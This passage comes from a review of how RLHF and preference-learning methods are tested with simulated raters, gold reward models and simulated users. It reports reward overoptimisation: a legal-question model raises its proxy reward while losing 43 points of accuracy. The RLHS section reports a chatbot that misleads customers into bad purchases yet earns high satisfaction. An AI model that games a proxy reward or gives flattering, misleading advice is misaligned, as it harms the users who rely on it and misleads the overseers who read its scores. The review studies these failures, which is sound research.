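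Feng and colleagues tested PILAF on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A Skywork reward model replaced the human raters, labelling pairs according to the Bradley-Terry formula, and later scored the trained models. In the version that trains on large batches of new pairs, PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% fewer labels. Its final reward was −9.80, compared with −10.16 for ordinary sampling, and it stayed nearer to the starting model. In the version that collects new labels at every training step, the final rewards were much closer (−4.88 and −4.96), though PILAF again stayed nearer to the starting model.

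Unlike Qwen's labels in ActiveUltraFeedback, this simulation accounts for raters being less certain about close pairs, so the 40% reduction in labels already reflects that kind of noise. But Skywork supplied both the labels and the scores used to measure the result, so the reduction shows only that PILAF can recover a gold reward efficiently. Feng and colleagues call for later studies with real human labelling.

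The results for PILAF and DRTS are compatible. DRTS chooses among responses from 30 models of very unequal quality, while PILAF's responses come from slightly different versions of one model, and the two use different simulated raters. If people judge close pairs as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, the share who choose each response shows how much better one is than the other. But if people fall back on habits such as choosing the response with more headings, extra labels on close pairs will mostly teach the model those habits.

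Other tests of active selection leave the same question open. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) trained reward models on selected pairs from a dataset published by Anthropic, then had each one pick the best of eight responses to new prompts. Its method beat the alternatives, but two other reward models scored the responses. The paper also reports each improvement as a percentage of the alternative's gain over picking a response at random. If an alternative raised the score by 0.50 and the new method raised it by 0.55, the improvement would be 10%, even if people could hardly notice the difference.

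*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared random selection with an active selection rule, using the same label budget for both. The active rule first selects prompts where the model is uncertain, then filters the response pairs by the gap in predicted reward. It did not consistently outperform random selection. The paper also notes that simple baselines can do surprisingly well under certain evaluators, so an active rule's lead may depend on the choice of evaluator.

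Without rerunning these experiments in full, researchers could learn a good deal about how many human labels it takes to match a given number of model labels. They could ask people to label a few hundred pairs chosen by each rule, and to label some of them twice. This would measure how quickly human consistency falls as the responses get closer, a rate that had to be assumed in the calculations above.

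## What if the simulated annotator is built on the method's own assumptions?

A test can be circular even when no model both supplies the labels and judges the result. Methods for handling preference data rest on assumptions about raters, such as that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula or that wrong labels occur at random. A researcher who generates labels from the same assumption guarantees that it holds in the test. Feng and colleagues, for example, derived PILAF from the Bradley-Terry formula and tested it on labels sampled from that formula. Such a test shows how well a method works when its assumption holds, but it can't show whether the assumption holds for people.

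### What did the gold reward model experiments establish?

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI made the gold reward model a standard research tool in 2022 with *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to measure how the true quality of responses changes as a system is optimized for a learned reward, and doing so with human annotators would have required too many labels.

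Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

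They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the optimised model gives every response the same probability as the starting model, and it grows as the two move apart. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score R:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
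- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In the best-of-n curve, α is the initial slope and β determines how soon the gains run out. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be 1.25 at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. Generating more than that would make the chosen response worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n curve using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Its coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. More labels raised the gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one and overoptimised by about the same amount.

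Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimised one really has become better at scoring well on the proxy. Testing it on new prompts with the same proxy therefore doesn't reveal the overoptimisation.

The experiment's weak point is that the gold model resembles the proxies. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a proxy generally cannot represent the true human reward, and that making the gold model larger than the proxy simulates this gap. But all the reward models in the 2022 experiment were GPT-3 models, so the gold model may have been easier for the proxies to imitate than a person would be. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warned that their results might not transfer to real settings, partly because reward models are substantially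 correlated. Their setup also leaves out any difference between what labellers choose and what they want.

### Do the curves hold outside the gold setting?

The human win rates in AlpacaFarm also rose and then fell, so the basic pattern isn't an artefact of gold models. It also appears with newer kinds of reward, such as the reward for meeting written criteria in *Rubric Dropout* (2026). On a medical benchmark outside the training data, the reference score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

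An answer key can also replace the gold model. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions with a proxy reward. The reward rose, but accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on four. Its answers also grew by 86 words and cited more sources.

In that study, accuracy was already falling at the first three checkpoints, with no sign of an initial improvement. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis of methods like best-of-n in which the true reward can follow several patterns, including a steady rise, an immediate fall, and a fall followed by a recovery. The pattern depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours, so researchers shouldn't assume that a little optimisation is always safe.

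The most direct recent test with human ratings covers only the beginning of the curve. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) took summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated, gave more weight to texts with high proxy scores, as a mild optimiser would, and calculated how much the average human rating rose. In most tests, one rater's scores were the proxy and the other raters' scores were the target.

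They predicted the gain with A√KL + B·KL, which is the 2022 best-of-n formula with A in place of α and B in place of −β. They estimated A and B from 30% of the texts and tested the prediction on the rest. The table gives the results at a KL divergence of 0.10. Each row uses its own rating scale.

| Texts and proxy | Average human gain | Average error, both terms | Average error, first term only |
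|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, human rater | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Translations, human rater | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.130 |
| Stories, human rater | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| Summaries, GPT-4o judge | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.017 |

The predictions are good, but they don't confirm the later fall. A formula with these two terms approximates the start of the curve for almost any proxy, whatever happens afterwards, and even best-of-2 sampling has a KL divergence of 0.19. For these predictions, Choi and colleagues also only reweighted existing texts. When they instead trained a language model with direct preference optimisation, the gain was about half of what ideal reweighting would have achieved, and they measured it with a reward model rather than with people.

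Other studies that drop the gold model tend to replace it with another model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods, but it measured quality by GPT-4 win rates. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier work relied on synthetic settings and adds what it calls a non-synthetic one. The reward model in that setting was trained on UltraFeedback, which a language model labelled.

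Gold experiments themselves have become larger. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They wanted to know how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M, which the 2022 experiment had not pinned down. Their theory puts it roughly in proportion to

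√min(log M, K)

where K is the limit on KL divergence. If K is not the constraint, going from a thousand comparisons to a million multiplies the ceiling by only √2, or about 1.4. Curves based on √log M explained 97–99% of the variation in peak gold score when the labels had no noise. Curves based on log M did almost as well, so the data support slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work.

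### What if the gold model resembles one of the methods?

A gold model can favour whichever method most resembles it, even if that method matches people poorly. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared two ways to build a judge that supplies labels for training a story-writing model. "Answer-Only" judges learned from examples to name the better story immediately, while "Thinking" judges were trained with reinforcement learning to reason first.

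The gold model was itself an Answer-Only judge. It had 32 billion parameters, came from the same Qwen3 family as all the other models, and was trained to predict which of two Reddit stories got more votes. On pairs of human-written stories, the Thinking judges agreed with it more often than the Answer-Only judges did. But when the judges labeled the training data for writers, the gold model rated the writer trained on Answer-Only labels higher in seven of eight settings.

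Raychev and colleagues then had a different, much larger Qwen3 model compare the best outputs in two of these settings. On the usual Elo scale, the gold model's ratings imply that the Answer-Only versions should win roughly 68% and 82% of comparisons. They won 17 of 40 and 25 of 40, or 52.5% overall, with a 95% interval from 41.7% to 63.1%.

The small sample suggests that the advantage was much smaller than the gold model indicated, and may have been zero. The second judge was also an Answer-Only model from the same family, so it wasn't a very independent check. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that part of the measured advantage could reflect "reference alignment rather than human preference". They also found that in one of these settings, 94% of the stories from the Answer-Only version began with the same line, which human readers would probably notice.

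### Why do Bradley-Terry labels favour methods that fit the formula?

Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with labels sampled from the Bradley-Terry formula. This changed 33.6% of the labels, but the √log M curve still explained about 95% of the variation for the smallest proxy. Errors sampled from this formula are unusually harmless, so the result is not evidence that reward models can tolerate human labels when a third of them are wrong.

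The simulated annotator's wrong labels fall mostly on near-ties, where a mistake does little harm, and their frequency indicates the size of the score gap. Suppose response A scores 1.5 more than response B, so that the annotator picks A in 82% of the sampled labels. Standard training looks for the score gap that makes these labels most probable, which is log(0.82/0.18), or about 1.5, the true gap. If the annotator had picked A every time, the method would have learned which response was better but not by how much.

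*Mind the Gap* (2026) proves a general version of this. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the model can represent the true reward, the usual loss has no approximation gap, meaning that the best reward model of that type predicts the labels as well as any rule could. The only remaining difficulty is finding that model from limited data.

People's preferences can depart from the formula in ways that more data won't fix. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives cyclic preferences as one example. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A, perhaps because a different quality stands out in each comparison. The formula's best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its average penalty is 0.693, compared with 0.673 for a method that predicts each pair separately.

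Raters can also have different preferences. If half of them strongly prefer long answers and half strongly prefer short ones, the labels split evenly, just as they would if nobody cared about length. The same paper cites a proof that pairwise labels alone can't reveal such groups, and that detecting them requires rankings of three or more responses. A simulated annotator with one gold score and Bradley-Terry noise has no such groups.

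A simulated annotator built on one method's assumptions can also affect comparisons between methods. Suppose a researcher compares a standard reward model with one designed to handle cyclic preferences or annotator disagreement. Labels generated from a Bradley-Terry model will tend to favour the standard model, because the other uses some of its data to estimate effects that aren't there. With human labels, the other model could do better.

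Researchers can make the simulation less one-sided by varying how far it departs from the assumption. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026), which is about ranking language models, adds a cyclic term, multiplied by a number γ between 0 and 4, to the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula. At γ = 0, the simulated choices follow the original formula. For two equally good models with a cyclic term of 1, the probability of preferring the first is 73% at γ = 1 and 98% at γ = 4. If a method still outperforms the others as γ rises, its advantage doesn't come from the formula, but the researcher still has to guess which value of γ is realistic for people.

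### Random errors make filtering look easy

Many researchers test a filter by flipping some labels at random and counting how many of the flips the filter finds. The test is easy to run and gives exact counts, since the researcher knows which labels are wrong. But it assumes that errors are unrelated to the content of the responses.

Consider 1,000 preference pairs with 200 wrong labels. The longer response is truly better in 600 pairs and worse in the other 400. A filter scores both responses with a reward model and removes the pair if the scores disagree with the label. The reward model is biased towards longer responses. It scores the better response higher in 95% of the pairs where the longer response is better, but in only 30% of the others, so it is right on 69% of pairs overall.

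In the first dataset, the wrong labels are random, with 120 in the first group of pairs and 80 in the second. In the second dataset, human annotators who favored longer responses made all 200 errors on pairs where the longer response was worse. For simplicity, we assume that within each group the reward model is as likely to be right on mislabeled pairs as on correctly labeled ones.

| | Random errors | Errors that favour length |
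|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels removed | 138 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
| Correct labels removed | 248 of 800 | 170 of 800 |
| Share of remaining labels that are wrong | 10% | 18% |
| Share of labels favouring the longer response, before filtering | 56% | 80% |
| The same share after filtering | 83% | 92% |

With random errors, the filter finds 69% of the wrong labels and halves the error rate, which would look like a good result in a paper. With errors that favour longer responses, it removes almost three correct labels for every wrong one. The 200 correct labels for shorter responses were the best evidence against the bias, and the filter removes 140 of them. If the same pairs misled both the annotators and the reward model, the filter could miss all 200 wrong labels.

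The last two rows show a problem that the usual count would not reveal even in the first dataset. The longer response is truly better in 60% of pairs, but the filter raises the share of labels that mark it as better from 56% to 83%. A language model trained on the filtered data would probably write longer answers.

Random flips are also hard to interpret when the original labels contain mistakes. Suppose 200 of 1,000 original labels are wrong, and the researcher flips another 200 at random. About 40 of these flips will turn a wrong label into a correct one. A perfect filter would leave those 40 alone and find the other 160, so the researcher would credit it with finding only 80% of the flips. It would also flag the 160 original mistakes that the researcher didn't flip, and the researcher would count these as false alarms.

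Human errors are unlikely to be as easy to filter out as random flips, since raters' inconsistencies can lean in one direction, as they did in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. A better synthetic test would concentrate errors on long answers, confident answers or difficult topics, and include at least one error pattern that the filter's own scorer shares.

### How well do cleaning methods work on real data?

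With real preference data, nobody knows which labels are wrong, so researchers usually judge a filter by how well a model trained on the filtered data performs. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, did this for 13 methods in the PrefCleanBench benchmark. Some methods use GPT-4o to check the labels. Others use reward models, either trained on the dataset itself or drawn from a committee of six public ones. The rest use rules of thumb, such as keeping prompts with many topic tags.

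The researchers applied each method to four preference datasets and used direct preference optimisation to train separate Llama3-8B models on the cleaned and original versions. A public reward model not used in the cleaning scored the models' responses, and GPT-4o compared the two models' responses to 200 prompts. The table gives the average reward and, in brackets, the share of GPT-4o's comparisons that the model trained on cleaned data won or tied.

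| Method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o check, remove pairs | 6.11 (49.0%) | 4.19 (67.5%) | 6.93 (73.0%) | 5.66 (47.0%) |
| GPT-4o check, flip labels | 5.77 (57.0%) | 3.99 (58.5%) | 5.75 (62.5%) | 5.30 (51.5%) |
| Committee majority, remove pairs | 7.29 (70.5%) | 4.25 (65.0%) | 8.48 (77.0%) | 6.83 (75.0%) |
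| Committee majority, flip labels | 7.01 (69.5%) | 4.03 (63.5%) | 3.18 (55.0%) | 5.46 (49.5%) |
| Keep complex prompts | 6.72 (76.0%) | 4.00 (63.5%) | 7.03 (78.0%) | 6.52 (55.0%) |

Removing the pairs on which most of the committee disagreed with the label gave the highest average reward on all four datasets. But that reward came from another reward model, which may share some of the committee's errors. In GPT-4o's comparisons, this method came first only on HelpSteer2. Keeping complex prompts came first on two of the other datasets, although that method doesn't use the responses at all. GPT-4o's comparisons didn't particularly favour its own cleaning, so the benchmark shows no obvious self-preference bias.

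The figures in brackets overstate the cleaned version's advantage because ties count in its favour. If a fifth of comparisons are ties, two equally good models would each win or tie 60% of the time. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods won or tied more than 50% of comparisons with GPT-4o as the judge, yet 10 of them lowered the average reward. Either ties explain much of the apparent success or the two evaluators judge by different criteria.

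Yeh and Li report high agreement between GPT-4o and people who compared responses for 50 prompts, all from one dataset and one cleaning method. This check supports using GPT-4o to judge that comparison, but it is too narrow to support a ranking of 13 methods on four datasets. Yeh and Li also point out that without true labels, their benchmark can't measure how many unreliable pairs a method finds or how many good ones it discards.

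The most convincing finding is that removing doubtful pairs usually works better than flipping their labels. Removal gave the higher average reward in 16 of the 20 direct comparisons. This is because removal lowers the error rate as long as the flagged labels are wrong more often than the rest, whereas flipping lowers it only if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong. In the example with random errors, 138 of the 386 flagged labels were wrong. Removing them cut the error rate from 20% to 10%, but flipping them would have raised it to 31%.

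Yeh and Li also looked at 50 HelpSteer2 pairs the committee had flagged. Many had poor prompts, such as a greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them. Some of the flagged labels were correct. A test with random flips would never include such pairs, because every bad pair in it is one whose correct label has been reversed.

### What does human verification add?

A small set of carefully checked human labels gives a filter a standard that doesn't depend on the filter's own assumptions. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to build one of the largest curated preference datasets, keeping 26 million of 40 million pairs. The paper used the dataset to train reward models rather than to study simulated annotators, but its experiments separate the contributions of people and models unusually well.

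The first stage went through eight rounds and gathered about a million pairs:

1. Human annotators checked some pairs under a strict protocol. They could use search engines and language models but had to make the final decision themselves.
2. A reward model learned from pairs that language models had labelled, and the researchers tested it on the human-checked pairs.
3. For each human-checked pair, the system looked for similar unchecked ones, and it looked for more of them where the reward model did badly. It retrieved up to eight if the reward model chose wrongly, but only two if the model gave the right choice a probability of 80%.
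4. Several language models labelled these new pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples.

The second stage used no people. Its final filter kept a pair if its label agreed with a reward model trained only on the human-checked data, and also with either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage.

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of this process in the first round, using average scores on reward-model benchmarks. Filtering extra pairs with language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which they say could be chance. Filtering with human annotation raised it by 2.3 points. Giving the language models human-checked examples raised the score 0.9 points above what it was without those examples, so human labels helped even when models did the labelling.

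How the annotators worked mattered just as much. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points, from 71.0 to 71.4. The gain rose to 1.1 points with notes on the type of task and what a good answer needed, and to 3.2 points with the full protocol and its tools. The three groups of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the 0.4-point gain could be due to chance. A researcher who checks a simulated annotator against quick human judgements may be using a standard that is hardly better than the simulation.

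More data didn't make up for poor labels. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs produced a reward model no better than the one trained on the small starting set. With curation, about 290,000 pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

Liu and colleagues also got consistent improvements from flipping the labels of discarded pairs, which seems to contradict PrefCleanBench. Their process probably identified wrong labels more accurately. If human-checked examples raise the share of flagged labels that are wrong above one half, flipping starts to help. A committee of reward models with no human reference may never reach that point, and its designers couldn't tell whether it had.

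The finished reward models also did better where style and quality conflict, as in the 400 pairs of the filtering example. RM-Bench tests this by varying the style of correct and incorrect responses. On its hardest part, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the 26 million pairs was right 86.5% of the time, while none of the nine earlier open models exceeded 62.8%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human checking, since the new model also had far more data. But the benchmark has fixed answers, so the model couldn't have raised its score just by favoring the style a judge prefers.

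## What happened when methods were tested on simulated raters and then on people?

Few researchers test a new way of collecting preference data on simulated raters and then on people. Two 2025 studies did both, and in each the method also helped with people. Neither study used the simulated rater's opinion as the final score, which is probably a major reason the methods worked with people. Studies from 2026 that compared simulated and real users in conversations are less encouraging. In one, a trained assistant scored 20 points higher than the untrained version with a simulated user, but people liked it no better.

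### Splitting long responses into claims

Raters who compare two long answers may skim them, or forget the first while reading the second. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested an interface meant to make the comparison easier. GPT-4 splits each response into short claims, each with one piece of information. The interface shows less relevant claims in lighter grey and draws lines between similar claims in the two responses. Raters can still read the full text.

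Shi and colleagues first tried the idea on 50 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. They simulated the ordinary interface by having a language model score the helpfulness of each whole response from 0 to 1. They simulated DxHF by having the model score the claims separately and then combining the scores. One version of the DxHF simulation ignored claims with low relevance, and another also gave extra weight to claims with a close match in the other response. The researchers then used the Boltzmann formula to turn the scores into choices, varying the rationality parameter β from 0 to 10. A choice counted as accurate if it matched the existing human label.

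Splitting the responses generally improved accuracy. Every version beat the ordinary interface when β was below 2, and the version with both extra features was the most accurate throughout. Above a β of about 3, the benefit levelled off. The simulation therefore predicted that DxHF would help most when raters were unreliable.

Part of this prediction may come from the paper's formula, which adds up the claim scores even though the paper describes them as averaged. Suppose two responses score 0.7 and 0.6 as whole texts. At β = 1, the rater picks the better one 52% of the time. If each has ten claims that average those same scores, the totals are 7 and 6, and the rater picks the better one 73% of the time. The simulated rater would be more decisive with DxHF just because the totals are larger. Larger totals can't be the whole explanation, because ignoring the less relevant claims reduces the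 totals but improved accuracy further.

The simulation also didn't reproduce how people read. The model scored every claim, while people skip some, get distracted and have to learn the interface. Nor could the simulation estimate how long a comparison would take. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that real readers concentrate on certain comparisons and give this as a reason for the human study that followed.

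In that study, 160 people each made five comparisons with DxHF and five with an ordinary interface. Accuracy was 61.6% with the ordinary interface and 66.3% with DxHF (p = 0.029). When the researchers excluded participants who were completely certain of their answers, the gain among the remaining 138 was 6.4 points (p = 0.006). Both results went in the predicted direction, although a rater's confidence isn't the same as β. Comparisons took an average of 18 seconds longer with DxHF.

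If raters' errors are random, one DxHF label is worth about two ordinary ones, by the same arithmetic as for noisy human labels in ActiveUltraFeedback. Each DxHF label takes 18 seconds longer, so the method saves time if an ordinary comparison takes more than about 18 seconds. But raters might also have done better with the ordinary interface if they had spent another 18 seconds on it, and the study doesn't separate the effect of the interface from the effect of the extra time.

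The bigger weakness is that the study used only ten pairs of responses. The p-value accounts for chance variation among participants, but not among pairs. An improvement of 47 points on one pair and none on the other nine would produce the same average. A follow-up with 36 people tested which features helped. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the links and about 63% without the grey shading. Each version was used for 108 comparisons, so participants made one more correct choice with the full interface than without the links, and four more than without the shading.

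### Asking for feedback after the outcome

A customer may be pleased with a shopping chatbot's advice and only later discover that it was false. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed in *RLHS* that raters see a simulated outcome before giving feedback, such as finding that the television they chose lacks the resolution they needed.

Llama-3.1-70B simulated both the customer and the outcomes. The simulated customer talked to two shops' chatbots, decided what to buy and judged which shop gave better service. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training pairs for each kind of task, then trained chatbots on labels given either before or after the customer saw the outcome.

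They measured success by a utility score based on a table of product facts that the chatbot could see but the customer could not. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. If two televisions have the required 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and the more expensive one 0.77.

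In simulation, a Llama 2 chatbot trained on immediate feedback had a satisfaction rating of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, and a utility of −0.71. One trained on feedback given after the outcome had a rating of 0.41 and a utility of 0.18. A researcher who scored the chatbots by the simulated customers' satisfaction would have picked the one that misled its customers.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people and randomly assigned each to one scenario and one of two Llama 3 chatbots. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could return the product, and a return counted as regret.

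| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The difference in utility is more than five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The two chatbots' immediate ratings were almost equal, so people didn't notice the bad advice at the time.

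But the simulation also suggested that immediate feedback rewards misleading advice. People rated the misleading chatbot only 0.05 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both chatbots were also trained entirely on Llama's labels. The study therefore confirms that people don't rate bad advice lower when they give feedback immediately, but not that training on their labels would have made a chatbot more likely to give it.

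An appendix compares Llama's feedback with people's. In each of ten scenarios, 30 people dealt with two shops and chose the one they preferred. Llama's choice matched the majority in all ten, and its decisions about what to buy matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true match rate as low as about 70%. Matching a majority of 30 people is also easier than matching a single person. The scenarios came from the training data, so the check is weak evidence about the more misleading replies that the chatbot learned to give later.

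### Why were these tests not badly circular?

Both studies scored the result against something other than the simulated rater's opinion. The DxHF simulation used labels people had supplied years earlier, and RLHS used product facts. There is no particular reason to expect errors in either standard to match a language model's preferences. A method that only exploited those preferences would have raised the simulated ratings without raising accuracy or utility, as happened with the chatbot trained on immediate feedback.

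RLHS's product table also exposed a flaw in the proposed method. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on feedback given after the outcome recommended a $950 model as the only suitable one, although a $770 model also had adjustable racks. The customer got the racks and had no reason to complain, because the simulated outcome covered only the product they had bought. The utility score for this purchase reflects the missed saving, since it is 0.81 instead of 1.

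The human labels used to score DxHF are a less certain standard than product facts. Annotators chose them by comparing whole texts, so a DxHF user who spotted an error the original annotator missed would be marked wrong. If anything, the scores understate how well DxHF works.

Both studies have other limits. Liang and colleagues wrote the product descriptions and assigned each customer a single requirement. Participants weren't spending their own money, and they chose questions from a short menu and read replies prepared in advance. Shi and colleagues left out pairs that needed specialist knowledge and pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 30 words, where a preference for long answers would matter most. Neither study trained a model on human labels, as AlpacaFarm's human pipeline did, so we don't know whether the extra accuracy from DxHF would produce a better assistant.

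### An assistant that improved only in simulation

Simulation is harder when the assistant holds a conversation, because the simulated person also has to write the next message. An unrealistic message changes both what the assistant learns and how well it appears to perform.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* by training copies of a small assistant with different simulated users. One simulated user was a language model prompted to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages. They kept everything else the same, including the two model judges that scored each conversation and supplied the reward.

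The table gives the judges' average scores out of 100. The last column uses a simulator that was fine-tuned on separate conversations and was not used to train any of the assistants.

| Assistant | With the role-playing user | With the fine-tuned user | With the unseen user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

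Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people for writing tasks such as blog posts and personal statements. Each person talked to two assistants side by side for at least five turns and picked the better response at each turn. The assistant trained with the role-playing user won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained one (95% interval: 46.5% to 54.9%), so the 20-point improvement in simulation brought no detectable benefit to people. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% with the one trained with the role-playing user.

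A test with only the role-playing user would also have missed the difference between the two trained assistants. They scored 88.5 and 88.7 with that user, but their scores were about ten points apart with the other simulators. Suh and colleagues suggest testing assistants with simulators they haven't trained with as a practical substitute for some human testing.

This would have identified the better assistant but not removed the false gain. Even with the unseen simulator, the assistant trained with the role-playing user scored 12 points higher than the untrained one. The same two judges scored every simulated conversation, so their preferences may account for some of those points. Those preferences can't explain the difference between the trained assistants in the human study, because both had learned from the same judges.

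Making the role-playing user more realistic seemed to help. On WildBench, a benchmark based on real conversations, the assistant trained with the basic role-playing user beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. Adding real opening messages and varied personas raised this to 61.3%, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 68.4% of the time. Using a larger model for the role-playing user brought no significant further gain, but using a larger model for the fine-tuned user raised its assistant's win rate to 75.0%. However, three language models judged these comparisons, and Suh and colleagues didn't test the assistants trained with the improved simulators on people.

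### Are simulated users too easy to deal with?

Language models playing customers are more cooperative than people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators contact the same customer-service agent about the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. People wrote very short messages in 29% of turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and were polite in 15% of turns, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. Simulators also tended to volunteer details that the agent would otherwise have had to ask for.

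The simulators also gave higher ratings than people did. GPT-5.1 rated the agent much higher on human-likeness and higher on willingness to use it again. An assistant tested in simulation could therefore benefit from both an easier conversation and a more favorable rating. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) also found that simulated users were more easily satisfied than real ones.

Fine-tuning on human messages worked less well here than it did for Suh and colleagues. All four specialised simulators in the study by Zhou and colleagues produced lower success rates than people did, apparently because they followed their assigned roles poorly. One sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. These were mostly small models, and playing a customer with a particular order number and set of demands is a more constrained task than continuing an open conversation. A simulator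 that works well for one purpose may need testing again for another.

An average success rate can also hide large errors. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks so that an agent's success rate with a user simulated by GPT-4o ranged evenly from 0% to 100%. The simulated average was therefore 50%, fairly close to the agent's 45.2% with US participants. But on tasks where the simulated rate was 0%, the agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time, and on tasks where it was 60%, only 39.0% of the time.

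Some of the error on the hardest tasks is probably due to how the researchers selected them. Each simulated rate came from five attempts, and an agent with a 20% success rate has about a 33% chance of failing all five. In a second simulation, the agent would have succeeded at least once on some of the "0%" tasks. This selection effect doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39%.

The agent's success rate also differed between groups of people, which the average doesn't show. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and one simulated user can't reproduce both figures.

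Simulation could also lead a developer to fix the wrong problem. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They attributed 49% of the failures with simulated users to the agent alone, but only 24.5% of those with people. When people were involved, the failure was usually caused mainly by something the user did, such as misunderstanding the task or carrying out only part of it.

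Researchers who only want to compare two versions of an assistant may not need realistic success rates, as long as the simulator gets the difference right. The evidence that it does is mixed. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites work by Kirk and colleagues that found similar slopes for participants and their simulated twins. But in Suh and colleagues' comparison of two versions of an assistant, the role-playing user got the difference badly wrong.

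### Is an independent outcome measure enough?

A fixed answer key prevents a simulated rater from grading its own work, but it doesn't make the simulated person behave realistically. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,298 people in the UK on medical scenarios, comparing their answers about what might be wrong and how urgently to seek care with answers supplied by doctors. On their own, three language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and a control group that mostly used internet searches or their own knowledge did better than the people using the models.

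When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated patients, the results were better than those of the human participants. They also varied less and correlated only weakly with the human results, even though the doctors' answers were independent of the simulator.

The transcripts suggest two reasons. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in at least about two-thirds of all conversations, but many people didn't include it in their final answer. Neither problem arises with a simulated patient that describes its symptoms fully and accepts good advice. RLHS's human study couldn't have revealed the first problem because its participants picked their questions from a menu.

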